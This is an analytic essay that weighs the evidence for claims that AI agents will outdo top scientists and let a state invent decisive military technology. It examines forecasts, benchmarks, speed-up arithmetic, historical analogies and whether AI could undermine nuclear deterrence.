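# Evidence for claims that AI agents will surpass top experts in science and invent new military technology

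## What is claimed, and what would count as evidence

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from huge quantities of text to produce new text, such as answers, arguments and computer code. An AI agent is such a model planning and acting over many steps toward a goal someone has set, using tools such as code, search or a simulator. At each step, the model chooses an action, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result. Agents already write software and run experiments on computers. Leaders of AI companies and some strategists claim that agents will soon do research better than the best human experts. Some of them also claim that a state with enough of these agents could invent new communications, air defences or strategic weapons that its rivals could not match.

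The military claim matters a great deal if it is true. Nuclear deterrence depends partly on submarines that an enemy cannot find, so a country that learned to find them would upset a balance that has held for decades. The claim is also hard to test, because nobody can run an experiment that gives only one of two evenly matched states a large number of AI agents that surpass top experts.

### The claims as their authors put them

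The best-known version comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he imagined a virtual country of 100 million AI "geniuses". He wrote that ten million of them could work on weapons research and development, and ten million each on military strategy, drone manufacture, intelligence and general science. He also wrote that a nation with such AI could be like an army of Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen if its opponent had no such AI, or was even three years behind.

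The passage is conditional on AI soon amounting to such a country, or anything near it, and it uses "could" when it makes the comparison. That condition depends on another, because Amodei expects the geniuses if the scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve predictably with more computing power, hold for another year or two.

In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) defined the kind of genius he means, which he calls "powerful AI", as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It would use a computer more skillfully than the most capable humans, work for days or weeks without supervision at 10 to 100 times human speed, and run as millions of copies. The essay put the number of these geniuses at 50 million. Both that figure and 100 million are numbers for a thought experiment, so the difference between them doesn't reflect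 any measurement.

The January essay is more specific about weapons. Amodei suggested that AI research could make one country's drones far superior to another's and harder to disrupt electronically, and that powerful AI might devise ways to detect and strike nuclear submarines. People who repeat these claims tend to leave out his caveats. He wrote that perhaps none of the threats to the nuclear deterrent is feasible, and he said of the essay as a whole, "Nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood."

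Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, raised the possibility of AI contributions to "more novel and geostrategically consequential breakthroughs" in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026). It named space and undersea warfare as areas where better algorithms would be valuable, but said models would have to become more innovative researchers in those domains before they could make such contributions.

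OpenAI staff describe a comparable scenario in *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), which asks readers to suppose that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. Ten years later, the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old rate. The US Navy's new Columbia-class missile submarines, whose deterrent value depends on being hard to detect, would then face sensors nobody had planned for. They offered this as an illustration and declined to predict dates. They called it "a still open question" whether AI can make surprising discoveries of the kind that have upset military balances before.

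Contractors make less guarded claims. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, a post for the defence supplier Scale AI, Tadross and Jonker (2026) promised "enduring strategic superiority" from networks of agents that plan and test military operations. This claim differs from Amodei's because faster planning with existing forces requires no new weapon.

### Forecasts, conditionals and reports

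It is easy to confuse a forecast that AI agents will surpass top experts with a report that they already do. No test today can confirm the forecast, though a trend, a plausible mechanism or the forecaster's past record can support it. People with access can check the report, because it concerns something that has already happened.

Amodei's sentence about the Marines is a conditional, so it is strictly neither. It could be true even if the geniuses never arrive. If they do arrive, a country might still fail to turn their ideas into weapons in time, which would make the sentence false. Evidence that models are improving quickly bears on whether the geniuses are coming, but not on what would follow if they did.

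Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #191*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, that 58% of Anthropic's staff expect Claude to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2027. This figure is a forecast, so it measures the staff's opinion. They probably know more than outsiders about unreleased models, but working for the company may also bias them.

In late November 2026, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. The newsletter is a second-hand source, but the proof exists in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Outsiders can therefore run the checker themselves and examine whether the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis.

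In *AI #197*, Zvi described a joint statement by three US government offices on recent cryptographic advances. A group of large technology firms also joined the government in urging a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Zvi was still waiting for the situation to become clearer. The announcement suggests that the agencies were worried, but it leaves unclear what, if anything, had been broken and how much of the work an AI did.

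Anthropic's September post reports that current models can write working flight-control software for simulated drones, and it also forecasts geopolitical disruption. The reported result is some reason to take the forecast seriously, but a model that engineers known systems well can still be poor at inventing new ones.

### Five steps from a test score to an advantage

"How does a marginal advantage on a frontier model become military domination?" asked Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, a reply to a later Amodei essay whose argument about a Chinese lead he found "more asserted than demonstrated". The route has at least five steps:

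1. beating experts at set tasks;
2. producing new correct results;
3. turning them into a working design;
4. building and fielding it;
5. keeping the advantage after the opponent responds.

Suppose a country wants its air-defence radars to tell small drones from birds, and its AI agents outscore its best radar engineers on ten thousand recorded radar tracks. The test could be scored only because someone already knew the right answer for each track, so the result doesn't show whether the agents can discover something that nobody knows.

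Even if the agents devise a new way of separating the echoes and specialists confirm that the mathematics is sound, the method may need more computing power than a radar vehicle carries, or a cleaner signal than heavy rain allows. If engineers solve those problems and a prototype works on a test range, the country still needs several hundred radar sets, a factory with spare capacity, crews who trust the alarms, and interceptors to fire at whatever the radar finds. Once the opponent notices its losses, it can change its flight paths, send cheap decoys, or attack something else, so the advantage might last for years or only for a month.

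If each of the five steps had a 70% chance of success given the one before, the whole chain would succeed about 17% of the time (0.7 to the fifth power). A believer could fairly reply that a country of geniuses would try more than one project. With ten independent projects at 17% each, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 84%. But projects that share the same factories, test ranges and trained crews, and face the same opponent, are not independent and can all fail for the same reason. These percentages are made up, but much of the disagreement about the military claim is about how far extra intelligence can ease those shared limits. Amodei himself notes in his definition of powerful AI that the response time of the physical world may slow it down.

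The steps don't always have to come in order, either. Combatants have modified consumer drones to drop grenades, which required no scientific discovery. So if AI is not shown to produce new science, that would count against the claim that it will invent new military technology, but it might still make familiar technology cheaper or quicker to produce.

### Measuring an agent against people

Most of the evidence at the first step comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. A claim that a system beats experts also requires a human baseline, which is the score of specified people on the same tasks under specified conditions. Whether the comparison supports the claim depends on who those people are.

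Anthropic tested how accurately models could identify where a photograph was taken, and used players of an online geography game as the human baseline. Champion players, the top 0.01%, had a median error of 151 km, and players in the much lower Gold division had one of 1,714 km. Claude Opus 5 had a median error of 181 km, so it would look superhuman if compared only with Gold players, even though champions did better. Claude Mythos Preview, at 37 km, beat both groups. The baseline was also only a proxy, because the players could move around in street scenes, whereas the models saw single still photographs from social media.

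The gap between the median expert and the best expert probably matters more for research than it does for maps. Amodei's definition uses Nobel winners as the standard. A model that outscores the median physicist on an exam may have reached the level of many people who will never invent a new sensor. Millions of AI systems at that level, working without rest, would still be useful, especially in engineering, where much of the work is routine. Passing the median therefore supports a prediction that known kinds of weapon will be developed faster and more cheaply, but predicting new kinds would call for evidence of how AI compares with the best experts.

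A score also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a budget of attempts. In Anthropic's drone simulations, the models had no internet access, no human partner and a fixed number of trial flights, so the team treated the results as a lower bound on what the models could do. Booz Allen's report on cyber attack, *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), similarly argues that people who judge a model apart from its harness, tools and degree of autonomy will understate the risk. A score can also overstate a model's ability when engineers build much of their own expertise into the harness.

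None of this measures uplift, how much better people do a task with the AI than without it. Measuring uplift requires a comparison, ideally between similar teams randomly assigned to work with or without the AI. A model that scores well on its own might transform the work of a small group without specialists but add little at a national laboratory that employs hundreds of them. The claim about rivalry between states depends on how much AI helps such laboratories. Anthropic acknowledged that its September tests did not measure uplift directly.

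### Simulation, field and war

In a simulation test, the environment and the equipment are both software. Researchers can repeat the test thousands of times under identical conditions, which makes it good for ranking models and tracking their progress. Its weakness is that the simulated world contains only what a programmer put there. Anthropic's team conceded that for engineering that must work on a battlefield, "nothing substitutes for testing in hardware".

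A field test uses real equipment, outdoors or on a real network, under conditions close to those of actual use. In *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, Jacobs described one run by the start-up Scout AI at a closed site in California. A large model planned a mission and delegated parts of it to smaller models on a ground vehicle and its drones, and one drone found and destroyed a truck. This is good evidence that the parts can work together outside a computer. But a single demonstration can't establish a failure rate, and the truck was unarmed. The company expected the system to need at least another year of development before deployment. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, said it is difficult to verify that such models behave reliably.

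Use in war is the only direct evidence about the fifth step, because it adds an opponent who is trying to make the system fail. But it is often poor evidence about causes, because there is no comparison group, tactics and supplies change at the same time as the software, and each side has reasons to exaggerate or conceal. A well-controlled simulation may show more about what the AI contributed than a real strike does, although the strike shows more about whether that contribution mattered.

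### Who gains from belief and from doubt

Anthropic sells the technology whose power Amodei describes, and Zvi noted in *AI #195* that it listed its shares in November 2026. Amodei also wants mandatory outside testing of advanced models and tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China, and both look more urgent to anyone who believes him. Quartz read his January essay as partly "a positioning statement". He is open about some of these interests. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quoted him saying that trillions of dollars a year tempt people to play down the risks, and that AI companies are themselves a danger.

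His rivals have their own stakes. Kara (2026), in *OpenAI-DoW Deal*, reported that OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, just after the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ended its agreements with that company. OpenAI has since announced a partnership with NATO. These interests give some extra weight to the caution of Pruet and colleagues, who work for OpenAI but still wrote that there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science. Scale AI, Booz Allen and Scout AI all sell to the defence market, and Scout AI held four Pentagon contracts when it demonstrated its drones.

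Governments buy AI and, to some extent, believe the claims made for it. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), the Pentagon's strategy of January 2026 aims at an "AI-first" force, and Beijing sees AI as an opportunity to disrupt American military superiority. A state can also gain when a rival fears it has made a secret breakthrough, whether or not it has, because the rival may hesitate.

Some parties also benefit from doubt. A developer that wants to avoid mandatory testing benefits if legislators think the danger is remote, and so does a military service whose budget depends on the ships and aircraft that AI would supposedly make obsolete. Campaigners against AI risk, by contrast, benefit when people are alarmed. One such group, the Future of Life Institute, supported the survey of 111 national security practitioners and experts reported in *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili,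 Verma and colleagues, 2026). Several respondents complained that officials lack the expertise to distinguish promotion from technical fact, and that the government has no independent capacity to evaluate the systems it buys. That leaves officials relying heavily on sellers to tell them what the systems can do.

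## Arguments from theory and history

No state has yet had millions of AI researchers, so the argument that they would bring military dominance rests largely on theory and historical comparisons. Four documents make this argument at length. The boldest is *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than the best people, to supply billions of automated scientists and engineers and compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call superintelligence a way to "fast-track all future military innovation". Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, a defence supplier.

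The other two papers are more cautious. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) came from Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. The second, by Jason Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI, followed three months later. Pruet co-wrote both, so they don't count as independent support for each other. The Los Alamos paper also proposes a large AI computing centre for defence research at the national laboratories, so its authors have a stake in the conclusion.

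Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. AI agents will match or surpass the best researchers, and a state will be able to run very many of them.
2. That much extra research labour will make military science advance many times faster.
3. The state will turn the science into working forces before its rivals catch up or adapt.
4. Forces that far ahead will dominate any opponent, including one with nuclear weapons.

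Amodei's "country of geniuses" is a version of the first premise, which examinations and experiments can test directly. Theory and history are relevant mainly to the other three premises.

### Whether more researchers make faster science

Generous and colleagues describe defence planning as an attempt to keep the pace of a country's own weapons programmes in step with the pace of the science that its adversaries can draw on. They argue that AI will put the two out of step. A submarine that enters service in the 2030s, for example, has to stay hidden until late in the century, so its planners must guess what sensors rivals will have by then.

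One historical argument estimates how long three AI advances would have taken at earlier rates of progress. Between 1994 and 2016, biologists' accuracy at predicting the structure of the most complex proteins rose from about 14% to 32%. At that pace, matching the accuracy that the AI system AlphaFold reached within a few years would have taken until the 2070s. FourCastNet's developers reported that their AI weather model ran forecasts up to 45,000 times faster than conventional simulation. Faster hardware alone, doubling in speed every 18 months, would not have delivered that gain until 2045. Another AI system found nearly 400,000 new stable inorganic compounds, which would have taken 160 years at the earlier rate of about 2,500 a year.

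These achievements are real, but the team picked fields in which AI had already succeeded, so they don't show what happens in an average field. All three fields had plenty of data and a clear way to score an answer. Most of the 400,000 compounds have been predicted by calculation but never made in a laboratory, and running a weather forecast faster is not the same as making faster progress in meteorology.

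Generous and colleagues concede that, to their knowledge, AI had not produced any breakthrough by November 2025 that could undermine American military superiority. They rightly add that a rival would keep such a breakthrough secret. The lack of public reports is therefore not evidence either way. The cryptographic advances that worried US agencies in late 2026 may turn out to be such a breakthrough.

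The Los Alamos team's better argument concerns problems whose answers are easy to check. One is factoring large numbers, and much of today's encryption is safe only because this is hard. Six experts from different fields of mathematics, each paid $20,000 a month, might at best produce one promising new approach to factoring in a year, for around a million dollars. By the team's estimate, AI agents could generate and test a thousand new algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. On those figures, each agent-generated algorithm costs about three million times less than the experts' approach, so it would be worth paying for even if it were a million times less likely to work.

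Factoring suits this method because anyone can check an answer by multiplying the factors together. The team puts new ways of identifying undersea vehicles in the same class, which is harder to accept. Checking a detection method against old recordings is easy, but a navy has to send a submarine to sea to learn whether the method works on a quiet one in rough weather. A thousand attempts by copies of one model may also all fail for the same reason.

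Agents' breadth of knowledge may help them as much as their numbers do. Generous and colleagues cite work by Sourati and Evans on discoveries in materials science. When the researchers who knew the necessary concepts were several acquaintances apart, discovery slowed by more than 50% on average, and in some cases by more than a decade. An agent that has read the literature of every field doesn't need to meet those researchers to learn the concepts.

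Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists quoted by Pruet and colleagues, raise the opposite possibility. If AI lets researchers get better predictions out of incorrect theories, they may keep those theories for longer, and whole fields could end up "stuck in an intellectual rut". In undersea sensing, for example, a model trained on thousands of recordings might predict very well which of today's submarines a sensor will pick up, and researchers might then lose interest in why the signal arises. If a rival then redesigned its propellers, the predictions would fail and nobody would understand the physics well enough to fix them. The argument is strongest for AI that only finds patterns in data, and weaker for agents that can propose rival theories and design experiments to choose between them, if agents can do that well.

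Pruet and colleagues contrast this warning with the Microsoft chief executive's stated goal of compressing the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, to show how widely the views reaching national leaders vary. They think new results are strengthening the case for a substantial speed-up, but that nobody has a sound way to project it.

### The submarine example and the bottleneck formula

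If OpenAI's tenfold speed-up applied to undersea sensing from 2030, the science would by 2040 reach the level planners had expected in 2130. The last Columbia-class submarine would not yet have made its first deployment in 2040, and its planned retirement is about fifty years before 2130.

The tenfold figure is an assumption, but Pruet and colleagues give a reason to think progress could come from an unexpected source. Superconductors are exceptionally sensitive to the magnetic disturbance a metal hull creates, and they would be much more practical at sea if they worked at higher temperatures. AI is beginning to show promise in the search for higher-temperature superconductors, although no one has confirmed a breakthrough.

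A tenfold gain in the whole field is also a much stronger claim than a tenfold gain in the part of the work that AI does. Computer engineers use a formula for the difference, known as Amdahl's law:

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of development time that AI speeds up, and s is the factor by which it speeds up that share. If a project used to take one unit of time, the part AI doesn't speed up still takes 1 − f, and the rest now takes f/s instead of f. The total speedup is the old time divided by the new time. The values of f below are illustrative.

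| Share of time AI speeds up (f) | Total speed-up if s = 10 | Years of progress, 2030 to 2040, if s = 10 | Upper limit, however large s is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 18 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 53 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 92 | 100 |

If AI makes half of the work ten times faster, the decade to 2040 brings 18 years of progress instead of the 100 in OpenAI's scenario. Even an infinitely fast AI leaves the rest of the work as slow as before, so a tenfold overall speedup would require AI to accelerate more than 90% of development time. The same requirement applies to Microsoft's 250 years of progress in 25, which is also a tenfold speedup.

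In undersea sensing, the work that remains slow includes building prototypes, waiting for ships and running trials in different waters and seasons. Even writers who expect AI to upset the nuclear balance accept this kind of limit. Govind Pimpale wrote in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that even infinitely capable AI would at some point stop speeding up a development programme, because people could not run the experiments fast enough.

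The formula is crude because it treats the list of tasks as fixed. Better simulation might let engineers skip some sea trials, and more test ships or robots could speed up the physical work. If the unaccelerated tenth of the work also went twice as fast, the overall speedup would rise from 5.3 to 7.1. But many more AI-generated ideas could lengthen the queue for trials. Neither the OpenAI paper nor the Los Alamos paper estimates f for any military field, so the tenfold scenario is a useful warning about long procurement cycles, but no probability can be attached to it from these papers.

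### From the laboratory to the battlefield

Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in, and the US-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition had 292 deaths and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had between 20,000 and 50,000 deaths and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the lopsided result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in areas such as guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

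That comparison implies a rate of progress. If one side's military technology advances S times as fast as the other's for L years, the gap at the end is (S − 1) × L years. A 20-year gap after three years requires an S of nearly 8, and a 30-year gap after one year requires an S of 31. If AI made 90% of the work ten times faster, overall progress would be 5.3 times as fast, and the gap after three years would be about 13 years. That lead might still be enough to win a war, but it is shorter than the one Aschenbrenner has in mind.

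The coalition's lead was also in equipment that its soldiers already had and knew how to use. Its aircraft had bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the ground war began, and its crews were better trained, so the casualty figures don't show how much the technology contributed. The war is fair evidence that a large lead in fielded technology can overwhelm a state that, like Iraq, has no nuclear weapons, but it provides little evidence about a state whose lead is mostly in its laboratories.

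Pruet and colleagues interviewed national security leaders, who often named adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, said the military effect of AI depends mainly on how well armed forces assimilate it. He compared an organisation that can't assimilate it to a guest at a feast whose jaw "is wired shut". Another interviewee thought officials had enough information about AI but did not believe it at a gut level.

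James Fearon, a political scientist, explains why assimilation is slow in his chapter of a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). An AI might have brilliant ideas for making drone swarms work, but people would still have to build the factories and settle thousands of small questions about production and use. People and departments also have different goals and information, and intelligence alone can't remove those differences. He concludes that the main military advantage may go to whichever state uses AI to make its defence industry far more efficient, and that this probably depends more on government and society than on the AI.

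Hendrycks and colleagues offer the atomic bomb as a warning to sceptics. In 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard read his remarks and sketched the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. The warning is fair, because eminent experts can be wrong about what is possible. But turning the idea into a weapon took twelve years and an enormous wartime project.

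Generous and colleagues draw a different lesson from slow procurement. Builders formally started the first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expect to finish it in 2031, and even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. If AI helped a rival find a weakness in these systems, the United States might be unable to repair it in time. This point is sound, but the rival faces the same delays if it has to build new equipment to exploit the weakness. These delays matter least when the attack is mainly software.

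Aschenbrenner acknowledges that unknown frictions could slow progress. He answers that AI will also solve robotics, and that robot factories would then build weapons in huge quantities. In the formula, robots would speed up the part of the work that AI research does not. That would weaken the objection considerably, but it requires a revolution in robotics at about the same time as the one in AI.

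It is also hard to predict from history who will benefit. Pruet and colleagues observe that general advances such as the marine chronometer, the telegraph and quinine have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have. Such technologies tend to spread. Neil Thompson, an MIT researcher they interviewed, expects AI to produce innovations in new places around the world and thinks this could shift the balance of power. If he is right, a permanent lead for one country is only one of several possible outcomes.

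### Whether AI could make a counterforce strike feasible

The claim of dominance over *any* opponent has to hold against nuclear states, which are protected by their second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that this ability would probably survive AI. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, they named three ways a state might take it away from a rival: destroying the rival's whole arsenal in a counterforce strike, disabling the networks that carry launch orders, or building defences good enough to stop the retaliating missiles.

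Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, while a "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance. They suggest that a strategic monopoly might come from a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can't hide, AI that pinpoints every mobile missile launcher, or missile defence that works. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably let a state pre-emptively destroy an adversary's nuclear deterrent.

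Pimpale (2026) makes a more detailed case in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* and in his longer essay on counterforce. He doesn't assume superintelligence. He argues that the sensing and interception technologies already exist in some form but are too expensive or too slow to deploy on the necessary scale. AI that automated most of the design and production engineering could cut unit costs by orders of magnitude. He places the scenario in the mid-2030s and estimates that a state with a large enough AI lead would need two to five years. The defender would respond, but the attacker could use its better AI to answer each countermeasure faster. Pimpale calls his analysis qualitative, because governments classify much of the information that a numerical one would need.

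Submarines are the hardest part of the problem. Winter-Levy said that they have tens of millions of square miles of ocean to hide in, that water blocks radar, and that they are so quiet they have occasionally collided with one another. AI could help by combining faint signals from many kinds of sensor, but navies can respond with decoys and jamming. The US Navy had a temporary advantage between the 1960s and the 1980s, when it was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than its own and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. But Winter-Levy said it was never good enough at tracking them for a disarming strike.

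AI is better suited to hunting for missile launchers that move by road, because this involves recognising patterns in satellite images and intercepted signals. The United States already collects more of both than its analysts can examine. However, Lalwani pointed out that a defender can make its launchers much harder to find with netting, tunnels and dummy vehicles, even without good AI of its own.

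Missile defence looks worse for the attacker, who must stop whatever survives the first strike. Winter-Levy said that the United States was discussing a system costing about $3.5 trillion over 20 years that might stop North Korea's arsenal, though not Russia's. Even if AI cut that cost to $350 billion, which the United States could afford, the system would still protect only against the smallest of the arsenals in question, and decoys are usually much cheaper than interceptors. Fearon adds that a state facing near-perfect missile defence would look for ways to deliver weapons without missiles, and Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo.

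The attacker would also need to be nearly certain of success. Suppose, for illustration, that it had a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and that failures were independent. It would destroy all of them only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per launcher, the figure rises to about 90%. Real failures would often share a cause, so these figures are only a rough guide. Winter-Levy noted that a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. Pimpale replies that missile defence would catch what the first strike missed. That would help, but two very complicated systems would then both have to work the first time anyone used them together.

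Fearon thinks AI helps least here. National air traffic software can learn from millions of flights, but nobody can rehearse a disarming strike against an opponent's real forces. An AI could simulate one, but the simulation would depend on its makers' guesses about secret equipment, and a leader would have no good way to check its estimate of success. Cyber attacks on launch networks are hard to rehearse too, because testing one on the real network might look like the start of a war. Some states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may instruct the commander to retaliate.

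Edward Geist, whose work Fearon draws on, goes further, arguing that no computer could combine all the sensor data well enough because the problem is computationally intractable. This seems too strong as a general rule, because intractability results often concern the hardest possible cases, and an attacker needs a good answer only in the case it faces. The defender can, however, make that case harder by adding decoys.

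Geist also expects AI to be good at deception. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts his view with that of Hendrycks and his co-authors. Geist thinks AI may act as a "fog of war machine" that hides nuclear forces and so preserves deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same phrase, but list the machine among the weapons that might destroy deterrence, because it could also hide an attacker's intentions. Both effects are possible, and which would dominate depends on whether AI helps more with hiding forces or with hiding an attack. Neither side has measured that.

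The disagreement between Pimpale and the sceptics is largely about speed. Lalwani accepts that a very rapid takeoff in AI capabilities could change the conclusion, and Pimpale accepts that keeping the ability to retaliate tends to be much easier than building a defence against retaliation. On the evidence available, the sceptics have the stronger case. The attacker has to manufacture and launch a great deal of new equipment, which AI research speeds up least, while the defender can begin with trucks, nets and dummy launchers. The defender's advantage would shrink if robots made factories much faster too, or if the defender noticed nothing until the equipment was in place.

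Even if nuclear deterrence holds, an AI lead could be very valuable against states without nuclear weapons, and in disputes over territory that a nuclear state doesn't regard as vital. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear states is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion, and faster American economic growth or better American drones would not change that.

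In the same RAND collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders think a rival's AI can do. A government might still attack to prevent a breakthrough that was never going to happen. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to use cyber attacks or strikes on data centres to sabotage any AI project that seems close to giving one state a monopoly of power. If they are right, the leading state may not get the years of undisturbed progress that the argument for dominance requires.

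Pruet and colleagues think the danger of the weaker side attacking depends on how military advantage grows with computing power. If it grows gradually, the weaker side loses more by attacking than by waiting, but if it jumps at some threshold, waiting may look worse. They give planning as an example of a possible jump. Some military moves look attractive but are traps, which a side can recognize only by planning far enough ahead, say eight decisions. A side whose AI can reliably plan ten decisions ahead could set such a trap for an opponent who can plan only six ahead, without inventing any new weapon.

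### Which premises anyone can measure

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers. Pruet and colleagues list twelve technical uncertainties that AI companies could help to reduce, grouped by whether AI changes the ability to use force, the resources that make a state powerful, or a state's understanding of its rivals. These include when AI will speed up militarily important science, how much computing power is needed to reach key thresholds, and whether AI can infer secrets from public information.

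Some of this uncertainty would yield to ordinary measurement, but the link to dominance over a nuclear state would not.

| Premise | What researchers can measure | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Agents match the best researchers | Scores and new results, compared with named experts | Ability at problems that nobody has yet thought to pose |
| Military science speeds up many times | Time spent on each stage of a project, with and without AI (which gives f and s) | Whether the same speed-up will hold in other fields, or for a decade |
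| A state fields the results first | Time from design to delivery, factory output, training records | How a rival will adapt |
| The lead defeats a nuclear state | Performance of single sensors and interceptors on test ranges | Whether a whole disarming strike would work |

Measuring f would be the cheapest improvement. A naval laboratory could time each stage of a sensor project, then do the same for similar projects that use AI agents. Pruet and colleagues call for large studies of AI's effect on science and propose two measures of national capacity: the sustained rate at which a country can produce AI output of a given quality, and how long computing power takes to become available after a government decides to redirect it in an emergency. These would measure a country's AI resources but not how much new technology those resources produce.

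Military research done by AI may be harder for outsiders to observe than earlier military research. The Manhattan Project needed whole towns of workers, and large programmes since then have usually left signs that a rival could watch for. One of the twelve questions on OpenAI's list is whether AI will make major discoveries possible inside a data centre, with very little visible from outside. If so, a state might know its own rate of progress quite well but have to guess its rival's.

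## Science examinations with known answers

Outsiders can test the claim that AI agents can match the best researchers more easily than any other part of the argument for dominance. They can give a model an examination made up of questions with known answers and compare its score with people's scores. Three of the best-known examinations are GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath. The leading models now get almost everything right on GPQA Diamond and on the hardest part of FrontierMath. Whether these scores mean that the models beat experts depends on who wrote the questions, who else took the examination, and whether the answer key is right.

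### GPQA Diamond

Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the 448 four-option questions in GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) and tried to make them impossible to answer by searching the web. Skilled people from other fields scored 34% with unrestricted web access and an average of more than 30 minutes, while blind guessing would give 25%. People who held or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting errors they recognised in retrospect. These figures appear in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses GPQA to study how models reason.

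GPQA Diamond is a harder subset of 198 questions. A question qualified only if both of the experts who checked it answered correctly and most of the non-experts got it wrong. This rule removes many ambiguous questions, but it also means that the expert checkers scored 100% on Diamond by construction, so their score is not a useful human baseline. The 65% figure is for the full set, which includes questions the experts got wrong, so it is not directly comparable with a model's Diamond score. A fair baseline would need experts who had no part in choosing the questions.

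GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 39% on GPQA's 198-question Diamond set when the benchmark came out in late 2023. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the new model scored 96.0%, or about 190 correct answers. The other five models in OpenAI's table scored between 92.6% and 95.3%. Astra leads the nearest of them, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, by only one or two questions, so the examination can no longer rank the best models.

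### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks founded, and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025 because models were scoring over 90% on popular older tests. Its makers intended it to be "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind" (*Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). It has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. Nearly 1,000 people, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, contributed questions and competed for a $500,000 prize pool, according to Epoch AI, the research institute that produces FrontierMath.

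The organisers tested each submitted question on several leading models and rejected any that the models answered correctly. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam — which its creators say is the toughest* (2026) reports that more than 70,000 attempted submissions yielded about 13,000 questions that the models failed to answer correctly, and that reviewers cut these to 2,500. One physics question concerns the forces on a sliding block attached to a rod. Another question, about the name of Jason's maternal great-grandfather in Greek mythology, tests knowledge that is irrelevant to weapons research.

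OpenAI's o1 had the best score at launch, 8.3%. That score is hard to interpret because the organisers had already removed the questions that models could answer, so models were bound to score low at first however much they knew.

Scores have since risen a lot. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests of models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first, at 55.5%. In OpenAI's September table, which let models use tools, Fable 5 scored 63.8%, its successor Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2%. The two sets of figures come from different test setups, so differences of a few points between them mean little.

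### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch AI built it with more than 70 mathematicians, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of AI in mathematics. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research level.

In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model can write and run short computer programs while it works. It submits its answer as a program that returns, for example, a whole number or an algebraic expression, and gets one point if the answer is correct and nothing if it isn't. Epoch AI doesn't give a human score, but it describes a typical problem as taking a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest as taking several days.

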